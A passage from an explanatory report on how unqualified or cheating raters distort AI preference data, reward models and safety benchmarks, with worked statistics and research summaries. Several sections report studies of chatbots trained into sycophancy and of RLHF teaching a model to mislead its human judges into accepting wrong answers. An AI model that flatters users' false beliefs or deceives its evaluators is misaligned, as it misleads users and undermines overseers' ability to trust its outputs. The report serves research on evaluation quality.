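The AI labels helped most with comparisons of chatbot answers, which produce preference data. In the tenth of simulated crowds where it did worst on that task, Dawid-Skene scored 0.41 or less, so it tended to rank cheats above real raters. Peer prediction with AI labels still scored about 0.77 at the same percentile.

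These results are promising, but a score of 0.85 means that a cheat outranks a real rater in about 15 of every 100 pairs, so a vendor shouldn't dismiss anyone based on this method alone. Some of the "real" raters may also have been cheating. At most a fifth of the simulated crowd copied an AI, while about a third or more of workers seem to have done so in the 2023 summary experiments. Older methods often did better when the only cheats were guessers or people who repeated the most common label. All five AI models are now old, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reward shared human mistakes if AI becomes much better than people at the task.

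A low score doesn't prove that someone copied. If the chatbot answers every question about paracetamol correctly, a nurse who works alone and is always right will match it every time and score zero.

### Disagreement or incompetence?

All of these methods can penalise people who notice something that their colleagues miss. Suppose that 90 raters from Spain and 10 from Mexico judge a message from Mexico City containing *coger*, a verb that is ordinary in Spain but vulgar in Mexico. The Mexican raters recognise a sexual threat, but the others outvote them. If this happens often, the Mexican raters' estimated accuracy falls and the vendor gives them less work.

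A subjective question may have no correct answer, in which case the majority can't be wrong about it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention medical diagnosis and sentiment judgements as areas where an objective truth doesn't always exist. He and colleagues argue that reducing varied human judgements to a single gold standard can make AI look more capable than it is.

Even people with similar training disagree. *ASA physical status classifications* (1978) examined how consistently anaesthesiologists graded patients' physical condition. Their grades varied widely for four patients, and the controversial factors were age, obesity, an earlier heart attack and anaemia. A vendor can use this kind of pattern to assess competence. A nurse who disagrees with her colleagues only about cases like those four is probably exercising judgement, but one who also disagrees about straightforward patients may not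 know what she is doing.

Defenders of statistical methods can reply that these methods don't simply reward conformity. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a biased rater may agree poorly with others and still provide a great deal of information. If a strict rater flags everything her colleagues flag and much else, the Dawid-Skene model can estimate that her "safe" labels are very reliable and her "harmful" labels less so. But this doesn't help the Mexican raters much, because they are more reliable on Mexican messages and perhaps less so on Spanish ones, and the standard model gives each rater one error table for both.

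A better remedy is to score the Mexican raters against one another. If all ten flag the same messages, they are unlikely to be guessing. They could still be using the same chatbot, so the vendor should also check whether they agree about messages that the chatbot gets wrong. This method needs enough raters in each group and accurate information about where they come from. If four of the ten accounts belong to hired workers in Kenya, the real Mexican raters could look inconsistent.

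Using gold items with nearly certain answers, as Liu and colleagues advise, also protects raters in the minority, because the vendor then penalises only clear mistakes. But it leaves the hardest judgements unchecked. For those, the vendor can give the developer all 100 votes, with each rater's country, instead of one majority label. That costs almost nothing, but the developer must then decide how a chatbot should treat a message that people in Madrid and Mexico City read differently.

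These methods don't help when only one rater is right. If a single toxicologist knows that a harmless-looking cleaning recipe produces a poisonous gas, her rating looks like a careless click in the statistics. Somebody who understands chemistry has to read her reasons.

### Paying an expert to look again

An expert can estimate what share of a batch's ratings are correct by re-rating a random sample. If she finds 80 of 100 correct, the share for the whole batch is probably between 71% and 87%. If she finds 320 of 400 correct, the range narrows to between 76% and 84%.

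Suppose a senior paediatric nurse earns $120 an hour and reviews 20 comparisons an hour, so each review costs $6. Having two such nurses independently review 400 ratings costs $4,800. If the batch contains 10,000 ratings at nearly $5 each, these reviews add about 10% to its price. Having both nurses review the whole batch would cost $120,000, more than two and a half times what the developer paid for it.

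A sample of 400 is too small to judge individuals if 100 contractors did the work, since it includes only about four ratings from each. To find the weak ones, the vendor can check suspicious ratings, such as those from contractors who often disagree with colleagues of the same background. This finds more mistakes per dollar but can't show how common mistakes are in the whole batch. For the same reason, the cybersecurity audit gives no overall error rate based on its 23.8%.

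Reviewers make mistakes too, but they seem to do better when they weigh competing arguments. Huang and colleagues had AI agents challenge specialists' labels with evidence, and the specialists then decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden gold items had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. The gain reflects the AI's help and repeated attention as well as the specialists' change of role from labeling to judging, so a vendor that only asks for a second opinion shouldn't expect as large an improvement. The vendor can still have the reviewer record her own choice before she reads the contractor's reasons.

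Some items will remain unresolved. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using outside specialists, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and repaired another 1,143 after two expert teams separately proposed corrections. They labelled the other 689 "uncertain" and noted the expertise needed to settle each one. A vendor could do the same with disputed ratings and leave them out of contractors' scores.

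Re-review is most expensive for the most difficult material. Huang and colleagues say that checking a single claim in a technical report can take hours. At two hours per claim and $120 an hour, having two experts each check 400 claims would cost $192,000. Checking only 20 would cost $9,600, but if 16 were correct, the true accuracy of the batch could be from about 58% to 92%.

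## What do unqualified ratings do to preference data and trained models?

Preference data always contains some wrong choices, and the harm they do depends largely on whether they cancel out. If one of two answers recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol, a contractor who clicks without reading will pick it about half the time. A contractor who reads carefully but can't judge the dose may pick whichever answer sounds more confident, and will then be wrong whenever that is the dangerous one.

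### Errors that cancel out

Most reward models convert the gap between two answers' scores into a chance of preference with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A scores *g* points more than answer B, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*g*)). Conversely, if a share *p* of raters prefer A, the gap *g* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

If 90% of sound judgements favour the answer with the correct dose, the fitted gap is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20. If random mistakes then reverse 20% of the labels, the correct answer keeps 72 of its 90 votes in every hundred and gains two of the other ten. That gives it 74% of the votes and shrinks the fitted gap to 1.05. Contractors who choose at random would have to make up 40% of the raters to have the same effect, because they match the sound judgement half the time by luck.

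The correct answer still scores higher, and more data can make up for the smaller gap. The last column of the table shows how many comparisons a developer needs to be equally sure which answer raters prefer, as a multiple of the number needed with no reversed labels.

| Labels reversed at random | Share favouring the correct answer | Fitted gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
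| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 6 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 16 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 68 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports this with an experiment that used 300,000 training comparisons, 33.6% of which had the wrong label. The results followed the same pattern as with clean labels, though slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the pattern appears.

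Random errors can still reverse the order of two answers if the errors are more common on some subjects than others, as they usually are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and estimates that almost half the labels are wrong in the worst public dataset it examined. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the politer of two otherwise equal answers, a gap of 1.39. A reward model that simply adds up the gaps will rank a curt answer with the right dose above a polite one with the wrong dose, because the dose gap of 2.20 is larger than the politeness gap. If random mistakes reverse 20% of the labels about doses but none of those about politeness, the dose gap shrinks to 1.05, and the model will rank the polite but dangerous answer higher.

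### Errors that lean one way

Suppose that qualified raters pick the correct answer 90% of the time, but unqualified raters pick it only 20% of the time because the wrong answer sounds more confident. If 30% of the raters are unqualified, 69% of the labels are right (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). If 60% are unqualified, only 48% are right. Once more than about 57% are unqualified, most labels are wrong and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer.

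When labels are wrong more often than right, collecting more of them makes the wrong answer more likely to win, as with majority voting. If each label has a 48% chance of being right, the chance that most labels favor the wrong answer is about 62% with 100 comparisons, about 89% with 1,000, and more than 99.99% with 10,000.

A vendor can reach the tipping point without hiring any impostors, for example if most of its licensed nurses work in orthopaedics and the question is about a premature baby.

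Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that even independent errors survive averaging if they lean the same way. They suggest that stress could be one cause, for example if people who label distressing material for weeks begin to reward different kinds of answer. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have no measurements yet. If they are right, checking that a rater holds a nursing licence won't do much to prevent this bias, because nurses get worn down too.

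### How training enlarges a small bias

A developer can use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several chatbot answers. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong dose in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers slightly higher because 52% of the labels favoured them. If the scores depend on nothing else, the developer keeps a wrong answer whenever at least one candidate is wrong. With four candidates that happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and with sixteen it happens 99.7% of the time. If 52% of the labels had favoured the right dose instead, the developer would keep a wrong answer only when all four candidates were wrong, which happens less than 1% of the time.

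Real scores also reflect clarity, length and much else, so the effect is usually weaker. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured it for sycophancy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a chatbot on human preferences.) They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored all the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

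Picking the best of a larger number of replies produced more agreement with the user's mistake on those questions and less on the others. That is good evidence that a reward model's leaning predicts what a chatbot will do, but the experiment didn't trace the leaning to particular raters. Shapira and colleagues suspect that part of it comes from raters who share the user's misconception. A rater who thinks antibiotics cure colds will prefer the reply that tells the mother to ask for them, whereas a nurse should know they don't work on colds.

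Their mathematics also shows that a biased majority doesn't always produce a biased reward model, because the model averages the gaps rather than the votes. For example, ten pairs of replies to one question might each have one reply that agrees with the mother and one that corrects her. In nine pairs, 60% of raters prefer agreement, a gap of 0.41 per pair. In the tenth, the agreeing reply is so obviously dangerous that 99% reject it, a gap of 4.60 the other way. The nine smaller gaps add up to only 3.65, so correction scores higher on average. Blatant cases, which almost anyone can judge, therefore offset some of the harm that unqualified raters do on subtle ones.

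### Do raters reward style over accuracy?

Some evidence supports the assumption that unqualified raters are misled by answers that sound more confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone and asked Prolific workers to look for errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The workers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more when the tone was authoritative. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality scores that other workers gave (0.68).

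For their main quality ratings, Hosking and colleagues accepted only native English speakers with a 100% approval rating for earlier work. Many vendors would gladly accept such raters, but these requirements don't measure subject knowledge or the habit of checking facts. The correlation between confidence and high scores doesn't prove that confidence caused the scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive. They had only preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive.

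*Search Arena* (2025) later found something similar with citations, using votes by members of the public on AI answers that cite web pages. Citations that supported the answer's claims made people more likely to choose it, with an estimated effect of 0.29. Irrelevant citations had almost as large an effect, at 0.27, apparently because voters liked seeing sources but didn't open them.

Researchers seem less swayed by long answers than voters on sites open to everyone are. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a site where scientists vote on AI answers to questions about the research literature. Answer length had an estimated effect of 0.141 on their votes, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 on the open sites. The scientists also favoured answers that attributed claims to the right papers. The sites differ in their questions and formatting as well as their voters, so expertise may not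 explain the whole difference.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also limits the *Search Arena* result. On a set of research questions, human judges preferred fewer citations overall and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. But anyone can spot such a mismatch without knowing whether the cited paper supports the claim.

### Can training teach a model to mislead its raters?

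*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. They gave 35 people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, three minutes to judge each answer. Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers these people accepted from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one. In a similar test with computer programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

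Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code, and in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they report serious faults. The reward model scored each argument without seeing the story. The model being trained saw so little of the story that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

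This greatly weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary training, but it makes the experiment more relevant to unqualified raters. A judge who can't see the story has only the argument to go on, much like a rater who can't tell whether a dose is safe. But when Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the reward didn't rise as accuracy fell. Training with a judge who lacks the facts may therefore teach a model very little, and won't necessarily teach it to deceive. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, so we can't tell from their results how well a better-qualified group would have resisted being misled.

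### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels directly by adding them to a dataset and training a model on it. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) labelled pairs of answers with a large reward model, which stood in for a perfect judge, and then introduced errors at rates from 5% to 50%. They trained a much smaller language model on these labels and counted how often the reward model rated the smaller model's answers above those it had given before this training.

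At error rates below 30%, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped somewhat when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%. The steeper decline at high error rates fits the Bradley-Terry table, where the number of comparisons needed rises steeply after 30%.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: random reversals, mistakes that are more likely when two answers are close in quality, and random misjudgements of each answer's score. All three did similar damage at the same error rate. But none of them creates a consistent bias towards one kind of wrong answer, so the reassuring result at 45% doesn't apply to raters who consistently prefer whichever dose is stated more confidently. The models were also tiny by current standards.

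*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) extends the finding to labels on a scale with several levels. When random labels replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of the real ones, the reward model's accuracy on a standard test was 80.4%, 75.7% and 72.2%. When all the labels were random, it fell to 53.2%, about chance. These results look less severe than Gao's partly because a random label is sometimes right. Accuracy on safety questions stayed at 74% or above until every label was random, and the paper suggests that safety preferences give a clearer signal. That is plausible for requests for bomb recipes but less so for questions about a child's medicine. The paper also found that a "systematic shift" did little harm, but the shift only changed how raters used the scale and didn't make them prefer worse answers.

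Two studies of more realistic mistakes are less encouraging. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used small AI models to supervise larger ones. The small models made reasoning mistakes, which tend to follow a pattern. The larger models first learned to imitate the small models' example answers, then trained on the small models' comparisons of answers. Training on the comparisons added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger models worse. In a mathematics test, comparisons from a judge that was always right restored the gains.

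Ye and colleagues got better results by using the comparisons to repair the example answers. If the judge preferred a new answer from the larger model, they replaced the original example with it and retrained the model. This method also worked better when people labelled under time pressure. It still depends on the judge being right often enough, so a rater who prefers the dose that sounds more certain would replace good examples with bad ones.

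Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied problems with checkable answers, which developers can train on without preference data. Earlier studies had reported that models learned almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because those answers were actually correct. Training on the remaining data gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on correct answers. The wrong answers had come from the same model they were training, so the training rewarded the model's own habitual mistakes. Something similar could happen when a contractor copies a chatbot's choices and the developer trains that chatbot on them.

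Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They checked 600 examples of questions turned into database queries and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary human mistakes damage a trained model. However, the task is very different from judging medical advice, and Zhu and Kang did not study the qualifications of the people who made the mistakes.

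### Training methods that allow for errors

One response is to change the training calculation to account for some wrong labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Normally, the less the chatbot favours the recorded choice, the larger the penalty, *L*, it receives. Let *L′* be the penalty if the rater had chosen the other answer, and let *ε* be the share of labels that random mistakes reverse. The new penalty is ((1 − *ε*)*L* − *εL′*) ÷ (1 − 2*ε*).

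At an error rate of 20%, the formula gives 1.33*L* − 0.33*L′*, and the effects of the wrong labels cancel on average. In the paracetamol example, it corrects the 74% support for the right answer to (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, which is the original 90%. The correction doesn't add information, so the developer still needs the extra comparisons. At an error rate of 50%, the formula divides by zero.

Correcting for random errors backfires when the errors lean one way. Suppose unqualified raters have cut support for the right answer to 48%, and the developer assumes that 20% of labels are randomly wrong. The corrected figure is (0.48 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or about 47%, so the developer becomes slightly more confident in the dangerous dose.

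Newer methods have similar limits. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) includes a test on pairs of handwritten digits, where the higher digit should win and 10% to 40% of the labels are reversed at random. This test covers only random error. For problems with checkable answers, Zhu and Kang tried five improved training methods on data with 50% wrong answers, and none did noticeably better than the basic method.

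*REALM* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability while the model trains, without gold items. In its tests, it always ranked the raters correctly. But when questions had only two options, as in most preference data, it estimated a reliability of 0.28 for a rater whose true reliability was 0.9. Such a method can reduce the influence of careless raters but, like the Dawid-Skene model, is unlikely to preserve the judgments of a few nurses when a confident majority disagrees with them.

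### Removing suspect labels

A developer can also clean the data before training. Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose answers were close in quality. This helped when raters made mistakes on close calls, but not when the errors were purely random, because those were just as common among the remaining pairs. Their filter used scores from the perfect judge, which a real developer doesn't have.

Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in *Clean First, Align Later*. The most successful method checked each label against six existing reward models and removed the labels that most of them disagreed with. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained chatbot's answers. Scores are comparable only within a row.

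| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove labels that most of the six reject | Reverse those labels instead | Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

Removing a label is generally safer than reversing it, because if the vote is mistaken, removal loses one good comparison, while reversal adds a bad one. However, the results for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, are erratic. Removing only the labels that all six models rejected lowered the score to 3.27, so a developer shouldn't expect the jump to 8.48 on its own data.

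Yeh and Li measured success with GPT-4o and another reward model, so they could have missed any bias those models share with the filters. Suppose the voting models also favor confident answers, and they remove 80% of the right labels and 5% of the wrong ones from a set of 100 in which 48 are right. Most of the discarded labels came from people who knew the correct dose. About ten right labels and 49 wrong ones remain, so the share of right labels falls from 48% to 16%.

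A developer that knows how its raters are biased can correct for it. Zhao and colleagues add a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a model doesn't rise in their ranking just by writing more. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a suitable penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the chatbot as little as possible. However, they didn't test it, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A developer can't design a penalty for a mistake that none of its staff has noticed, such as a misreading of *constipado*.

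### Replacing raters with AI

A developer can have an AI make the comparisons, often by applying written principles. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) says that in many cases reward models already outperform raters without expertise, and that only the best human labels can improve them further. If so, buying ratings from unqualified contractors makes a developer's reward model worse. Using AI feedback directly is also more transparent than getting it from a contractor who secretly copies an AI's choices, because the developer knows which model it is relying on.

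Using an AI judge removes much of the careless error in ratings, because it doesn't click at random or claim false credentials. Its remaining mistakes are more likely to be in the same direction, as they were when AI models judged Reddit users' distress.

Gao and colleagues collected figures showing that crowd workers disagreed with the reference labels on 19% to 37% of comparisons in one test, while AI judges disagreed on 15% to 34%. The best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o3, matched scientists' votes only 65.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Current models may do better. A developer can check by having people it knows to be nurses judge a few hundred of the comparisons the AI judged, and then use the AI only for the kinds of question where it agrees with them.

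### Do verified credentials lead to a better model?

No study seems to have shown that unqualified ratings affect trained models. Showing this would require training one model on labels from people whose licences someone has checked, training another on labels from people who only claim to have licences, and comparing the results.

The closest experiment is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). When raters saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points. When they also received guidelines and a description of what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. The same raters worked under both conditions, so the experiment shows the effect of better information, not credentials. It may suggest that good instructions can make up for some missing expertise, at least on general questions.

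Two other sources give sensible advice about labels but don't measure the effect on trained models, so their support is indirect. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) concludes that experts are often essential for labelling material such as legal texts, while the pooled labels of non-experts can be reliable for simpler work. It also warns that a uniform group of experts may agree because they share a bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls expert judgement "non-negotiable" for evaluating medical advice, but accepts that crowds with strict quality control are often the only feasible source of large preference datasets.

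The case for checking a nurse's licence therefore rests on three claims: qualified people should make fewer errors in a consistent direction, averaging ratings does not remove such errors, and training can amplify them. All three are plausible and the last two have good support, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

A developer could fairly cheaply measure how unqualified ratings affect a trained model. Verified paediatric nurses would rate 10,000 comparisons, people who only say they are nurses would rate the same 10,000, and the developer would train one model on each set of ratings. At nearly $5 a rating, this would cost just under $100,000, plus the cost of training the two models. A separate group of paediatric nurses could then judge both models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

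## What do unqualified ratings do to safety datasets and benchmarks?

Developers also use contractors' labels to measure how often a finished chatbot gives harmful answers. Wrong labels make that figure wrong, so a developer may release a dangerous model or spend months fixing one that was already safe enough.

### Rare harms and costly misses

Most conversations are harmless, so a rater may see hundreds before a dangerous one. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports OpenAI's estimate that between 0.07% and 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations about problems such as psychosis or suicide. Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on prompts it has chosen for their high risk.

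Missing a harmful answer usually does more harm than raising a false alarm. VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, is scored accordingly. It rates a chatbot "High Potential for Harm" if the chatbot misses a sign of suicide risk, and "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" if it detects a risk where there is none. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the test with clinicians' judgements.

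Overall accuracy hides this difference. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 chatbot answers are harmful, and three people label all of them:

| Rater | Harmful answers missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 500 | 0 | 95% |
| Unqualified, catches 60% of harmful answers and flags 5% of harmless ones | 200 | 475 | 93% |
| Cautious nurse, catches 90% and flags 20% | 50 | 1,900 | 81% |

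The nurse has the lowest accuracy, but she is the best choice if missing one harmful answer is worse than raising ten false alarms. False alarms still matter, because a filter trained on them will block harmless questions.

Many safety judgements also need medical, legal, scientific or local knowledge. For example, an answer that tells a tenant to stop paying rent until her landlord fixes the heating may be good advice in one country and get her evicted in another. A rater who doesn't know the local law has no reason to flag the answer, because it is polite and sounds helpful.

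### How the measured harm rate goes wrong

The unqualified rater in the table catches 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 20% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, such raters correctly flag 12% of all answers (0.2 × 0.6) and wrongly flag another 4% (0.8 × 0.05), so the developer measures a harm rate of 16%, which is too low. If only 5% of the answers are harmful, the raters correctly flag 3% and wrongly flag 4.75%, so the measured rate is 7.75%, which is too high.

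| True harm rate | Measured harm rate | Share of flagged answers that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 89% |
| 20% | 16% | 75% |
| 5% | 7.75% | 39% |
| 1% | 5.55% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 5.06% | 1% |

The measured rate is correct only when the true rate is about 11%, the point at which missed answers and false alarms cancel out. It never falls below 5%, however safe the chatbot becomes. If a developer cuts harmful answers by three-quarters, from 20% to 5%, the measured rate falls by only about half. A cut from 1% to 0.1% barely changes it.

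The labels are also bad training data. When 5% of answers are actually harmful, about 61% of the answers that the raters flag are harmless, so most of the examples of harm that a filter learns from are wrong. The raters also miss 40% of the harmful answers, which then enter the training data labeled as safe.

Unqualified raters can rank two chatbots in the wrong order if one chatbot's harmful answers are harder to spot. Suppose 5% of chatbot A's answers are harmful and raters catch 60% of them. Chatbot B gives harmful answers 8% of the time, but they sound so confident that raters catch only 30%. If raters also wrongly flag 5% of each chatbot's harmless answers, the measured rates of harm are 7.75% for A and 7.0% for B, so B looks safer.

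### Recovering the true rate

A developer that knows how often its raters make each kind of mistake can correct the figure. Let *h* be the true harm rate, *c* the share of harmful answers that raters catch, and *f* the share of harmless answers that they wrongly flag. The measured rate is *m* = *ch* + *f*(1 − *h*), which rearranges to:

*h* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

For the measured rate of 16%, the formula gives (0.16 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05), or 20%. For 7.75%, it gives 0.0275 ÷ 0.55, or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If raters flag harmful and harmless answers equally often, their labels contain no information about harm, and the formula can't be used because *c* − *f* is zero.

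*c* and *f* are hard to find because the developer needs people whose skill it has confirmed to identify the harmful answers in at least a sample. Suppose it uses self-described nurses instead, and they miss the same 40% of harmful answers as the contractors and label everything else correctly. Measured against the nurses' labels, the contractors seem to catch every harmful answer, and the "corrected" harm rate comes out at 3% instead of the true 5%.

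The sample also has to be large. Suppose verified nurses identify 400 harmless answers, 20 of which the contractors had flagged. The contractors' true false-alarm rate is then probably between 3.3% and 7.6%. Even if the developer knew that *c* was exactly 60%, the corrected harm rate could be from 0.3% to 7.8%. With 4,000 harmless answers, the range narrows to 3.7% to 6.1%, but at $6 per expert review, reviewing those answers alone would cost $24,000.

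For a single batch, the developer may do better to use only the nurses' labels. If the nurses find 20 harmful answers in a random 400, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%, with no correction needed. The formula becomes more useful when the same contractors label many more answers of the same kind. The developer needs a fresh sample when testing a new chatbot, because the contractors may be worse at catching that chatbot's mistakes, as they were with chatbot B.

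AI judges need the same check. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests how safely AI models act as counsellors, compares an AI judge's verdicts on 100 dialogues with those of two experts. The judge's verdicts matched the experts' 78% to 87% of the time, and it flagged more than 91% of the dialogues they considered harmful, but after correction for chance, agreement was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Such a gap can arise when nearly all the items have the same label. If the experts called 85 of the 100 dialogues harmful, for example, a judge that caught 79 of them but also flagged nine of the 15 harmless ones would produce figures like these. A judge that flags 60% of harmless conversations would be useless for measuring a harm rate of 5%.

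### Community members, outsiders and AI models

Direct comparisons of how clinicians and lay people rate the same chatbot answers are hard to find. The evidence is better on whether members of a community judge that community's messages differently than outsiders do.

In Aquilina and colleagues' study of distress on Reddit, participants also judged whether each poster was seeking support. Members of each community, such as veterans, knew which forum the posts came from, and those who didn't already use it browsed it for five to ten minutes. Outsiders saw only the post. The researchers combined each group's ratings with the Dawid-Skene model and compared the resulting labels. After correction for chance, agreement between the two groups was 0.44 on the severity of distress and 0.64 on whether the poster was seeking support.

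Individual members matched their community's combined label on whether a post showed distress 82.3% of the time, compared with 80.5% for outsiders. The gap may be small because the researchers deliberately chose many posts with obvious signs of distress, which almost anyone can recognise. On its own, a difference of 1.8 percentage points would hardly justify an expensive search for veterans.

The groups differed more on the 40 posts the researchers picked at random from each forum. Outsiders thought 86.3% of the veterans' posts were seeking support, compared with 62.7% for veterans. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. On posts from non-binary people, community members were clearly more likely than outsiders to match the community's judgement of distress.

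A rating can match the community's view and still be wrong about who is in danger. Veterans may understand one another's understatement, or they may share a habit of playing down distress. The study also can't separate the effect of being a veteran from the effect of knowing that a veteran wrote the post. Participants reported their own identities, so the real difference could be larger if some of the "veterans" had never served, as was apparently true of most in Bell and Gift's survey.

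*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested whether AI models could label comments in place of Bangla speakers. The researchers collected 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students, whom they describe as domain experts, each gave every comment one of six labels, such as "violence", "offensive" or "not hateful", and the majority label became final. The researchers then had 17 AI models label the comments while posing as people with different identities.

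None of the models met the researchers' standard for a human-like annotator, which was based partly on a separate exercise with 55 people. GPT-4o Mini's chance-corrected agreement with the students was only 0.42 when it was told to answer as a politician. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different labels about 31% of the time depending on whether it was posing as a journalist or a non-journalist. These models are old, but the results are a warning against asking a chatbot to play a local rater instead of hiring one.

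Some of the disagreement may come from the labels themselves. One comment says a man called Papon should be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB, Bangladesh's cricket board. The students labelled it "violence". Hitting someone with a shoe is also a common form of humiliation in South Asia, so another Bangla speaker could reasonably choose "offensive". When the researchers reduced the number of labels, removing "offensive" improved the models' accuracy the most, which suggests the categories overlap. Three students chose the labels by majority vote, which doesn't measure how often a fourth student would have agreed with them.

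### When verified clinicians disagree

Raters with confirmed qualifications can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and how much harm it could do.

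The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on every quality, ranging from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Overall, only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). But their levels of disagreement on suicide and ADHD differed by only 0.14 points on the five-point scale, so they disagreed substantially about both.

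The psychiatrists agreed least about whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2, while psychiatrist A gave only scores of 3, 4 and 5. If a developer counted any score below 3 as a failure, the same answers would have a failure rate of 0% according to A and at least 92% according to C.

Interviews with the psychiatrists explained the difference. C gave high scores only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, and checking the two psychiatrists' certificates again wouldn't show which position the developer should adopt.

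The study included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common each view is in the profession. Jafari and colleagues also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later say that higher harm scores mean more harm. C's average harm scores were above 4.7, so C may have found the answers either almost harmless or very dangerous. The researchers' account of C as the psychiatrist who saw the most danger assumes that higher scores mean more harm.

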